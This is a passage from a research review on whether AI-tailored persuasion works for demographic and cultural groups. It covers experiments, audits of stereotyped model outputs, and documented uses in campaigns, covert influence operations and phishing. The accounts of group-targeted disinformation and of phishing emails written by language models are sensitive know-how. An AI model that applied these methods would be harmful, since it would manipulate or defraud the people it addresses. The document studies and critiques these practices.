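Tailoring can add little even when groups differ greatly in how much messages move them. Suppose an argument about cost moves older people by 8 points and younger people by 4, while an argument about fairness moves them by 5 and 3. The cost argument works best for both groups, so tailoring adds nothing. If the fairness argument moved younger people by 5 points instead, tailoring would raise the average effect across two equal groups from 6 points to 6.5. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages move different demographic groups in broadly similar ways, which would keep the benefit of tailoring small.

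A designer must also find out which message is best for each group. Dividing a test sample equally among 24 groups makes the estimate for each group almost five times as uncertain ($\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$), so the designer will often choose the wrong message. This may be why Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from adding a second attribute. A language model working from a group label needs no such test, but it can pick a worse argument than the generic one without anyone noticing, as seems to have happened with sanctions on China.

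In a published letter criticizing Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, Teeny and Matz (2024) argued that GPT-4 had hardly tailored the messages, and that tailoring to simple demographic facts should be expected to produce null results. They reasoned that someone who doesn't think of themselves as a 45-year-old graduate has no reason to respond to a message written for 45-year-old graduates. They expected tailoring to work better with traits that affect how people see the world, such as personality or moral values.

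Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that the tailoring in their experiment was slight and that richer data might work better. But they argue that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information, unlike personality scores. They also note that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the experiments cited against it.

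The later experiment with 77,000 people weakens the objection about thin profiles. A person's reasons for an opinion seem at least as relevant to changing it as their extraversion score, yet using those reasons added less than half a point. The objection still has some force, because Rahman and colleagues got a larger effect by telling the model exactly which facts to use at each step, whereas most of the other models received a profile without instructions on how to use it.

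A related objection is that a single conversation can't show what an agent might achieve over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested long exposure, though not tailoring. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of normal use, one version began adding arguments against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

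The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of users with the persuasive version ever had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the whole effect came from those users, it was about 0.06 standard deviations each, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Familiarity and repetition didn't make up for the lack of a sustained argument. Short experiments may therefore exaggerate how persuasive agents are in daily life, even if they understate what tailoring adds.

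Caffier and colleagues' studies offer some evidence that matching helps less when the generic message is already good. In both studies, participants gave more likes to matched posts than to generic ones when people had written them, but not when GPT-4.5 had. GPT-4.5's generic posts were already more popular than any of the human ones, which left less room for matching to increase likes. The evidence is weak because donations did not follow this pattern.

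### An experiment that could decide it

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the generic message and the amount of information in the profile in the same experiment. They could write a weak and a strong generic message on each of several issues, then produce versions based on one label, several labels and the person's own reasons. If tailoring doesn't help because the generic messages are already strong, it should still improve the weak ones. If the problem is that profiles contain too little information, the benefit of tailoring should grow as more is added, even for the strong messages.

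Each tailored message would need a mismatched counterpart, such as the message written for another participant chosen at random, so that the two are equally specific and differ only in how well they fit the reader. All versions should be about the same length and contain the same number of factual claims, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims matter more than personal data. The experiment should also include a version that uses test results to choose the argument for each group, as Tappin and colleagues did. Otherwise, a null result could just mean that the model chose the wrong arguments.

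The researchers would then have to repeat the messages over several weeks and measure behaviour as well as opinions. If the benefit of a group label fades as the agent learns about each person, the versions based on labels should gradually become less persuasive relative to those based on the person's own answers.

Such an experiment would need around 44,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.43-point advantage of one version over another, judging by the precision Hackenburg and colleagues achieved with about 91,000. For the same chance of detecting a two-point advantage, it would need only about 2,000. A designer might reasonably choose the smaller experiment, because a benefit too small for it to detect would rarely justify writing, checking and maintaining separate versions.

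A future experiment should also include more than one country. The experiments that compared group-tailored messages with a generic one took place in the United States, and none adapted messages to a national culture. Country predicts people's values better than age or sex does, so a null result for age and sex doesn't show whether Raveena's appeal to family would be more persuasive than a well-written generic appeal.

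## Audits of what language models write when told the reader's group

An audit can help show whether language models exaggerate how groups differ, as GPT-4.5 may have done in its donation appeals. The auditor changes only the label for the reader's group in a request to a model and compares the resulting texts. One pair of texts proves little, because a model usually writes different messages even when it gets the same request twice. Auditors therefore collect many pairs and check whether the difference between groups exceeds this ordinary variation.

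### Climate messages by age and sex

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, audited three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Each wrote 50-word messages encouraging Americans to support either clean energy or fossil fuels (labelled "pro-energy" in the prompt). Each model wrote 16 messages, one for each combination of two sexes, four age groups and two positions. Adding a region of the United States and a theme, such as patriotism or health, gave 440 more messages per model.

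Some of the messages are close to caricature. Mistral Large wrote to older men that they would "save cash for fishing trips", and ended a message to young women with the hashtag "#CleanEnergyQueen". Llama sometimes got the task wrong. It wrote to older women that the benefits of "pro-energy" included "mobility and reduced fatigue", although the prompt had defined the term as support for oil, gas and coal.

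To find out which words a model favours for one sex, Islam uses an odds ratio. Suppose "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero, and the ratio is

$$\frac{(25+1)/(500-25+1)}{(10+1)/(600-10+1)} \approx 2.93$$

Islam's paper reports 2.47 for this example, but the formula gives 2.93. By either figure, the odds that an adjective is "driven" are well over twice as high in messages to men.

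Odds ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. If a word appears once among 50 words for men and never among 50 for women, the ratio is 2.04. Islam found that the odds of words such as "confident" and "ambitious" were about four times higher for men with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and 1.4 times higher with Llama. But each model wrote only eight messages per sex, so a few words could have produced those ratios.

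The ratios for age have a more basic problem. Each is supposed to compare one age group with the other three combined, but for words expressing warmth, the published ratios exceed 1 for all four groups in all three models, and reach 12.1 for GPT-4o's messages to people aged 45 to 64. A word can't be much more common in every group than in the rest, so the calculation must contain an error. These ratios therefore can't support Islam's conclusion that models write more warmly to older people, though it may still be right.

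### Scoring how forceful a message is

Islam also designed a Persuasion Bias Index, which scores how forceful a message's wording is. It adds three parts:

$$\text{PBI} = \frac{H-L}{H+L} + \frac{C-G}{C+G} + 0.1\,N$$

$H$ and $L$ count verbs that portray their subject as having high and low agency (control over events), respectively. $C$ counts markers of certainty such as "will" and "must", $G$ counts hedges such as "can" and "might", and $N$ counts imperatives.

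One of Mistral Large's messages to men aged 45 to 64 includes the lines "Your experience can power this change. Join us." The software found only low-agency verbs, only hedges and two imperatives in the message, so it scores −1 − 1 + 0.2 = −1.8. If "can" is the only hedge, replacing it with "will" would raise the score to 0.2, though few readers would find the message much more forceful. The software also highlights the nouns "trips" and "storms" in other messages, apparently because it misclassified them as verbs.

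Averages over hundreds of messages are more informative than single scores. The table shows them for the messages with a region and theme.

| Average score | Reader | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Bias Index | Women | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| | Men | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Certainty (−1 to 1) | Women | −0.19 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| | Men | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
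| Imperatives per message | Women | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.30 |
| | Men | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

All three models hedged more when they wrote to women, which is the clearest result. The overall index differed significantly between the sexes for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral Large (p = 0.41). The models used slightly more imperatives with women, so they didn't write more forcefully to men in every way. Agency contributed little to Llama's index because only 70 of its 440 messages contained a verb from either list, and the published averages imply that the rest were counted as zero.

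The gap in certainty is about 0.3 standard deviations for each model, so scores for messages to men and to women overlap by 86% to 89%. Men's and women's answers in the World Values Survey overlapped by 97% on average. Hedging and values are different, so the comparison can't prove that the models exaggerate gender differences, but it gives some reason to suspect that they do.

GPT-4o and Llama scored highest on the index when writing to people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral Large when writing to people over 65. These scores don't support Islam's conclusion that the models also wrote more assertively to younger people. All three models did write less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any other group.

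Islam also reports that adding a region and theme, as a real campaign would, widened the gaps between groups. But Islam judged the 16 messages per model without this context too few to test, and calculated the index and the formality scores only for messages with it. The audit therefore shows that gaps exist when models have context, but not how large they would have been without it.

### Warmth for women, directness for men

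In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) audited 13 models with two sets of 150 requests. One set asked for messages to people the user knew, such as a coworker who might swap lunch shifts. The other asked for political arguments, such as the case for lowering the voting age to 16. Each request came in two versions that differed only in whether they used the word "female" or "male".

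When a user asked Llama 3.3 to persuade a brother to learn a language together, it described the plan as "a game-changer for our careers", while for a sister it wrote about "quality time together". The user hadn't asked for a message tailored to either sex, but one word describing the recipient changed the reason as well as the tone. This is deep adaptation, and the user may never notice it. The political requests, by contrast, explicitly asked the model to target a female or male audience.

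GPT-4o acted as judge and compared each pair of texts on 19 categories, including appeals to emotion, logic and authority, politeness, directness and warmth. On each category it gave a score from −3 to 3 for how much more the first text showed the quality than the second. Language models that judge pairs may favour whichever text comes first, so Pauli and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. With $a$ as the score when the text for a woman comes first and $b$ as the score when it comes second, the final score is

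$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

If the judge gives the first text one extra point regardless of content, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the result is zero. If the judge gives 2 in one order and −1 in the other, the text for a woman scores 1.5.

Across the models, texts for women were generally more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships. Texts for men were more direct, focused more on practical goals and relied more on logic. They also used more language that stresses competence and independence, which psychologists call agentic language.

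Pauli and colleagues excluded GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from the political part because these models refused many of the requests, so the political results cover only the other ten models. A refusal prevents stereotyped targeting, but it doesn't show that the model would have written even-handedly. All three models wrote the personal messages, which showed the same kind of stereotyping.

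The researchers checked the judge in several ways, using Llama's texts:

- Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, ranked the 19 categories similarly (correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments).
- Replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones barely changed the ranking (0.99 for both), so the judge wasn't simply reacting to those words.
- Human annotators also more often chose the texts for women as warmer and the texts for men as more direct or assertive.

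These checks are good evidence that the pattern is not an artifact of the judge, but weaker evidence of its size, since two judges can rank the categories alike and still disagree about how large the differences are. Pauli and colleagues measure a model's total gender gap by adding up the absolute differences on all 19 categories. Several of those categories overlap, so a warmer text may count as more affectionate, more communal and more focused on relationships.

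When GPT-5-mini was asked to reply in 15 languages besides English, the stereotypes largely persisted, and the size of the gap did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages. This would make sense if the model applied the same associations whatever language it wrote in. But the requests were always in English, and a request in Vietnamese might produce a different result.

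### Do readers want these differences?

Different texts for women and men would suit their readers if women preferred warmer messages and men more direct ones, but neither audit tested whether they do. In earlier experiments, GPT-4's matched political messages did no better than generic ones, which gives little reason to expect a benefit, though the matched messages often used several labels at once.

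To find out whether the labels help, researchers would have to show both versions to men and to women. The labels help only if each sex responds better to the version written for it.

Even a difference that readers like could do harm. In the language-learning example, the sister hears less about her career than the brother does about his. Pauli and colleagues worry that such messages could reinforce traditional gender roles. One message would hardly do that, but a model used by millions of people could repeatedly give women fewer practical reasons without any user choosing this.

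Newer models may still have the problem. In personal messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger gender gap than the older GPT-4.1. It is unknown how models released since then would score, but Islam's audit would be easy to repeat on them because it needs fewer than 500 short messages per model and its prompts and code are published.

### Naming a country

Models also change what they write when a user names a country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared answers to users who named their country with answers to users who wrote in English without naming one. All three models tested, including versions of Claude and Gemini, shifted towards collectivist values by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations.

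For comparison, the average gap between two countries in the World Values Survey was 0.39 standard deviations, so the models may overstate cultural differences. In the earlier worked example, such overstatement could cancel the benefit of tailoring. However, the two scales aren't equivalent, because the same shift amounts to more standard deviations if a model's answers vary less than people's do.

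The user's language had less consistent effects. Claude's answers became more collectivist when the user named their country and also wrote in their native language, while Gemini's became less so. The third model responded to the stated country regardless of the language. A designer who translates an adapted agent's prompt could therefore change its values unintentionally, in a direction that depends on the model.

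Shifting a model's answers towards a culture's supposed values also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites research in which changing the prompt's language and cultural framing brought models' survey answers only slightly closer to people's actual answers.

### Choosing a suitable tone

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise the style that suits a culture. They worked with experts to choose six situations in which good manners vary by culture, such as offering food, giving criticism and talking about one's achievements. They combined these with eight relationships, such as husband and wife or boss and employee, to produce 48 short conversations.

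Each conversation ends with a choice of five replies that make the same point in different styles. In one, a friend asks someone who failed an exam what changed afterward. The proud reply mentions a "superior study routine" and predicts success in every future exam, while the humble one says failing was a reminder to work harder. Three people from each of eight countries chose the reply they found most appropriate. Five models then had to choose a reply for each country.

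On average, the models chose an acceptable reply in 64% of conversations for the United States and the Netherlands, but 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models handle Western norms best.

The scoring makes these percentages hard to interpret. The researchers number the replies from 1 to 5 and accept a range around the annotators' average, which is wider when the annotators disagree. In their example, the range runs from 1.25 to 2.67, which they round to accept replies 1, 2 and 3, so a model choosing at random would be right 60% of the time. The test therefore tends to be easier for countries whose annotators disagree more, which could explain some of the gap between countries.

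Under this method, the annotators who defined a country's norm can also fail the test for it. If three annotators choose replies 1, 3 and 5, the accepted range is 2 to 4, so two of the three would fail. This is again the problem of within-group variance, which three people are far too few to measure.

The annotators' answers suggest that a country label isn't enough to choose a tone. Indian annotators considered expressions of gratitude more appropriate at work than in the family, where people take help for granted. An agent that used one "Indian" level of politeness in both settings would be wrong in one of them. A persuasive agent's role therefore matters, since an exercise coach who talks like a relative should follow different manners from one who talks like a doctor.

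### Advice that hardly changes

The health questions in CCBENCH test a model's advice as well as its manner. Like GPT-5.2, the other models tested generally failed to accommodate patients who follow their culture's norms. When the five models had only earlier conversations as evidence, their answers suited 3% to 7% of the norms that patients followed and 38% to 52% of those that patients avoided.

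Varadarajan and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. For GPT-5.2 it is

$$\frac{2 \times 6.5 \times 51.7}{6.5 + 51.7} \approx 11.5\%$$

The model rarely accommodated a norm that the patient followed, which an ordinary average, at 29%, would not show. The more of their culture's norms a patient followed, the less well the answers suited them. Afghan patients fared worst, with an average score of 8.8%.

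This is compatible with the audits in which one word changed the whole message, because the requests and the measures differed. Islam, and Pauli and colleagues in their political requests, named the group and asked for a message aimed at it. The patients in CCBENCH asked for medical advice and only hinted at their norms. The audits also counted any difference in wording, whereas CCBENCH required a particular change in the advice. A model can adopt a stereotyped tone and still give a patient advice that ignores how their family makes decisions.

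For Afghan and Nepali patients, the models adapted better to norms of communication, such as reluctance to discuss a subject, than to norms of practice, such as letting elders decide. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that models may pick up style more than substance. But most of the advantage on communication norms came from patients who avoided the norms, and for Maori patients the models adapted better to norms of practice.

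### Guessing a culture from a name

A user's name may act as a group label even if nobody intended it to. Many chatbots store the name, and users type it when they want help with an email or a CV. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested whether a name alone makes a model presume a culture. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, told models "My name is" followed by the name, and then asked general questions about food, clothing and traditions.

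Another language model judged whether each answer leaned towards the culture the name came from. Models favour some countries even for anonymous users, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which the same suggestions appeared when no name was given. On average, names raised the rate of suggestions from the matching culture by about 5 percentage points for clothing and 4 for traditions. The effect was much stronger for Japanese and Korean names. For Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names it was sometimes negative, possibly because people in other countries have the same names.

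The judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. Many of its errors should occur both with and without a name and cancel in the subtraction, which makes the 9% error rate a less serious problem for measuring an effect of 5 points. The remaining errors matter more for small effects, so the large effects for East Asian names are more reliable than the small ones elsewhere.

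This kind of guess is risky because some names are used in several countries. The table gives the proportion of answers that leaned towards each country.

| Name | Countries favoured |
|---|---|
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, United States 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |

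A Portuguese user named Maria is far more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because people from less prominent cultures get suggestions from a dominant one. In the earlier worked example, an agent choosing among seven equal groups should tailor its message only if its guess is right at least 57% of the time. A guess based only on a name like Maria can hardly be right that often. Even if the agent correctly guesses where a name comes from, it may be wrong about the person, who could be the grandchild of immigrants.

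If a model wrongly guesses what a user wants for dinner, the mistake does little harm because the user can ask for something else. A wrong guess in a persuasive message is harder for the reader to correct, because they don't see the guess and may just find the argument odd.

### One group, several cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue: a first name, African American dialect, past conversations and an explicit label such as "Black male". They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or sex.

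For each cue, the researchers measured how the answer to every question changed when the cue was added, then correlated these changes across cues. Two lists of Black names that shared few names produced almost identical changes (a correlation of 0.99). Names and explicit labels agreed fairly well (0.84), but dialect agreed poorly with the other cues (0.49).

The kind of cue mattered more than the group. Changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but changes for the same group correlated at only 0.66 when the cues differed. Much of what looks like a response to race may be a response to having any name or stored conversation in the prompt. Dialect changes the wording of the question, while the other cues only add something before it.

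*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) compared six cues to a user's group across seven models and found that the choice of cue could change conclusions about bias. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made the model more favourable to Black users and others made it less favourable, so an auditor who tried only one cue could have reported either result. Overall, the cues agreed more than they did in this example.

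The studies by Islam and by Pauli and colleagues both stated the reader's sex outright, which limits how far their results apply. A campaign that instead gives a model a list of voters' names might get weaker or different stereotypes. An auditor should test the system with the information it will have when deployed.

### Culture first, then personality

In *HiCAP*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to build a model that adapts to a culture without treating all its members alike. The model sets a basic style, including tone and politeness, from the user's culture, then adjusts it for the user's personality. In 2010, Rehm recommended the same layering for animated characters, but with the character's personality instead of the user's.

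A language model processes text in a series of layers. HiCAP adds a gate to each one, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the layer's new computation to use and how much of its input to keep. With $m$ as the gate value set by culture and $r$ as the value set by personality and the words so far, the combined gate is

$$g = (1-\alpha)m + \alpha r$$

The weight $\alpha$ grows from layer to layer, so culture has more influence in the early layers and personality in the later ones. If a gate's value is 0.6 based on culture and 0.2 based on personality, the combined value is 0.5 in a layer where $\alpha$ is 0.25, and 0.3 in a layer where it is 0.75.

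Training also penalizes the system when the average gate strays from the cultural value. This stops personality from overriding culture, but it disadvantages people unlike the average member of their group, whose style ought to stray furthest.

HiCAP describes personality with five traits, each either high or low. That allows 32 profiles per culture, so HiCAP still tailors to groups, though smaller ones.

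If the user has given no profile, HiCAP infers one from the conversation. On dialogue from Chinese television dramas, it identified the five traits with an average accuracy of 70.6%, against 66.1% for GPT-4o. It was right about agreeableness 85% of the time but about openness only 57%, not much better than a coin toss. If errors on the five traits were independent, it would get all five right about one time in six.

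Shen and colleagues tested HiCAP's replies on those dramas and on 3,000 questions about everyday situations in six countries. Its replies were slightly closer in meaning to the reference replies than GPT-4o's were, scoring 0.711 against 0.704 on the dramas and 0.700 against 0.694 on the questions. HiCAP runs on a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, so matching GPT-4o is an achievement. But the researchers give no margin of error for these differences. The other main measures, such as variety of vocabulary and predictability of the text, are weak evidence of whether a reply suits anyone's culture.

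The researchers also removed parts of HiCAP one at a time. Removing the gates made the vocabulary less varied and the text less predictable, so the gates contribute something. No test removed culture while keeping personality, or reversed their order, so the tests don't show that culture should come first. Three other language models rated HiCAP's replies as about 98% fluent and coherent, but no human readers from the six countries judged whether the style suited them.

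## Use in politics, advertising and fraud, and the law that applies

Campaigns, advertisers and fraudsters already tailor messages to cultural and demographic groups. Investigators can often recover these messages but can rarely establish whether they changed anyone's mind, because the senders seldom kept a comparison group.

### Russians posing as Black Americans

The best-documented political case involved human operators rather than language models. Around the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed as Americans on social media. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they used targeted adverts, false news articles and their own posts to try to deceive tens of millions of users. Roll Call (2019) quotes the committee's finding that they targeted no group of Americans more than African-Americans. *Russian trolls' chief target was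 'black US voters' in 2016* reports that they tried to deter Black people from voting. More than 66% of the agency's Facebook adverts contained a term related to race.

In *Black Trolls Matter*, Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022) found that the agency's Twitter accounts posing as Black activists drew more likes, replies and retweets per tweet than accounts using its other invented identities. These counts don't show that the tweets changed anyone's mind, since people often share a post because they already agree with it.

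Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring persuasion by linking the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys taken before and after the election. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and the people who saw the most posts were strong Republicans, so the study provides little evidence about Black voters. It also didn't cover Facebook or Instagram.

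### Campaigning in other people's languages

In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent recorded calls in which AI made his voice speak languages he doesn't know, including Mandarin and Yiddish. Fortune (2023) reports that the calls promoted city hiring events, so they were government messages, not campaign ones. The calls didn't disclose that Adams speaks only English or that AI had generated them. Adams told reporters that people stopped him in the street all the time, which suggests at most that they had noticed the calls.

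In the same year, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, became the first candidate to use an AI caller that could hold a conversation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). By 2026, translation was a routine feature of campaign software. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a tool that turned English drafts into personal messages in Spanish or Hindi, which supporters could send to friends on WhatsApp.

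Higher Ground Labs reports one of the few tests of such tools in *Using AI for Multilingual Voter Outreach and Translation*. It invests in political technology, so it has an interest in the tools doing well. The AAPI Victory Alliance, an Asian American political organisation, compared human and AI translations of messages in six languages, including Korean and Hmong. People preferred the AI version by 52% to 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance unless about 2,400 or more people took part. The AI had also "optimized" the content, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of translation. An average over six languages could also hide a poor result in one of them. The test measured which text people preferred and didn't check how they voted.

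### The 2026 midterms

AI was common in the campaign for the US midterm elections, but most documented uses were not tailored to particular groups. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 200 AI-generated adverts by October, backed by an estimated $100 million. That was about 1% of all campaign advertising. One advert showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis, and it would have been the same for every viewer.

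Text-message agents fit the definition of a persuasive agent better. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes language models that campaigns load with approved material. The models can hold thousands of conversations a day, in which they record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. An agent that responds to one voter's stated concerns tailors its messages to that person, even if the campaign chose whom to text by age or district.

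*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (OPB, 2026) reports figures from Vector Political, a company that sells such agents. The company said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These self-reported figures measure willingness to talk, and even someone who argues with a chatbot for hours may not change their opinion.

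### Invented members of a group

AI companies have also published accounts of covert political operations that used their models. Some operators posed as members of a particular group, and others adapted material for a particular group.

| Operation | Group | Output | Reach rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncle Spam", linked to China (2025) | Posed as US military veterans | Posts on both sides of US disputes | 2 |
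| "Data Center Bandwagon", linked to China (2026) | Posed as Chinese immigrants, mothers, students and workers in the US | Comments and images | 1 |
| Malaysian election platform (2026) | Voters, by constituency | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| French advertising agency (2026) | Readers in different countries | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news (2026) | Rural party supporters with limited literacy | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |

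The first two come from OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the rest from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that doesn't spread) to 6 (a policy response or a call for violence).

The Malaysian platform came closest to tailoring messages systematically to groups. Its operators loaded census data and millions of voter records, then planned messages about race, religion and royalty for each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The French agency rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. In Bangladesh, the operator made a judgment about a whole population of readers and wanted simple stories "so even village people understand".

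Hardly any of this drew a visible response from real people. Most of Uncle Spam's posts on X got few or no likes. The Malaysian operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures, and the software was designed to inflate them. There was no evidence that even the Bangladeshi operation, which had the highest rating in the table, had an audience beyond the accounts that carried its videos.

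The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades, so a low rating doesn't show that tailoring fails. Even a well-written message has no effect if only other fake accounts see it. Among the operations Anthropic describes, those that reached the most real people used established state media. For example, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its material on the radio every day and was rated 4, and its access to radio mattered more than how well it refined its message.

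The companies also see a biased sample, because they often catch operations before an audience could form and can't see those that run on self-hosted models. Operations can also use a group as cover with little AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian front organisation that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, produced much of its published research themselves.

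Some operators now target individuals. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had a model read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and talk to their contacts. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic reports no measured effect on opinions in this case either.

### Adverts on Meta's platforms

Advertising offers better evidence, because platforms count responses. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested group tailoring on Facebook's owner, Meta, in a study published in 2026. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote adverts for newspaper articles, aimed at women, men, adults aged 18–24 or adults over 55. The models tailored in three ways:

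- Linguistic adverts imitated how the group supposedly talks.
- Conceptual adverts added a theme from outside the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual adverts emphasised something already in the article, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men.

The researchers chose the best-scoring adverts for one travel article and showed them to people in the United Kingdom, alongside a generic advert and a picture with no text. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people. The table gives the percentage who liked, shared, saved or commented.

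| Audience | No text | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

No type of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall. Imitating older people's language reduced their engagement (p = 0.005) to about the level of the picture alone.

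The raw percentages vary more than that conclusion suggests. Linguistic adverts beat the generic one by six points among both women and young adults. Either gap would look significant on its own, but neither would remain so after correcting for the 12 comparisons between a tailored advert and the generic one. Both groups also responded more to the picture alone than to the generic advert, so the generic text may have been weak for them. With samples this size, the test would reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, though a real advertiser would be happy with a gain of two.

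Meta's system further complicates the comparison because it splits the audience between versions but then shows each version to the people it predicts will respond. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as the causal effect of the wording, though the results do describe what an advertiser would get.

In a separate survey, 800 people chose among the four adverts with text. Men, women and young adults most often picked the generic one, which had no such lead on Meta. Older adults narrowly preferred the conceptual advert for themselves, but thought other people their age would prefer the linguistic one, which was the version older people responded to least. People can evidently share outsiders' mistaken stereotypes of their own group, which is a problem for designers who rely on panels.

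The researchers ran the adverts again without choosing an audience and let Meta's system decide who saw them. With the picture alone, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Adding text in a style aimed at women cut that to 54.4%. Text that emphasised parts of the article likely to interest young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. But two of the three styles written for older people cut that group's share from 14.1% to about 8%.

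An advertiser can reach more of a group without naming it or holding any data about its members, because the advert's wording alone can influence the platform's predictions, which use personal data. This matters for the law because the business that writes the message may not be the one that holds the profiles.

### Fraud

Fraudsters choose which groups to target by what they can take from them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers made contact by replying to the men's social media posts about golf. OpenAI reports that the scammers used ChatGPT to help write their messages, but does not say how many people answered.

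Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by language models to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for one. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar people could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The experiment shows that a model's emails can deceive some older people, but it can't show that writing for older people made the emails more effective, because it had no younger group or generic email for comparison.

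Individual tailoring has produced higher click rates. In an earlier experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. For one group, software gathered public information about each person and used it to write them an email, and about 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% of the group that received ordinary phishing emails clicked. The ordinary emails may also have been worse written. The participants were not a sample of older people, so the difference between 54% and 11% does not measure the advantage of individual over group tailoring.

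A small gain in persuasion is worth more to a fraudster than to a health service. If adapting a message to a group persuades one more person in a thousand, a clinic has little reason to maintain separate versions, but a scammer who sends a million emails gains a thousand more victims at almost no extra cost.

### Data protection without a profile

Fraud is illegal however the fraudster words the message. Legal persuasion is harder to assess. For example, a lender might put a chatbot on a website read mainly by one immigrant community. The chatbot tells every visitor that a good child provides for their parents, then offers an expensive loan to pay for that support. It appeals to the group's values and stores no personal data.

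The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses such data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, for example their economic situation, interests or behaviour. A loan chatbot that gives every visitor the same script doesn't evaluate any of them. The lender has made an assumption about the website's readers as a group, which isn't personal data about any one of them.

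The GDPR can still apply to a lender that stores nothing, because processing includes collecting and using data, even for a second. If a visitor types their name and income, the chatbot is processing personal data and the lender needs a legal basis. This processing still isn't profiling, and it gives the visitor no obvious way to object to the appeal to family duty, which would have been the same without the data.

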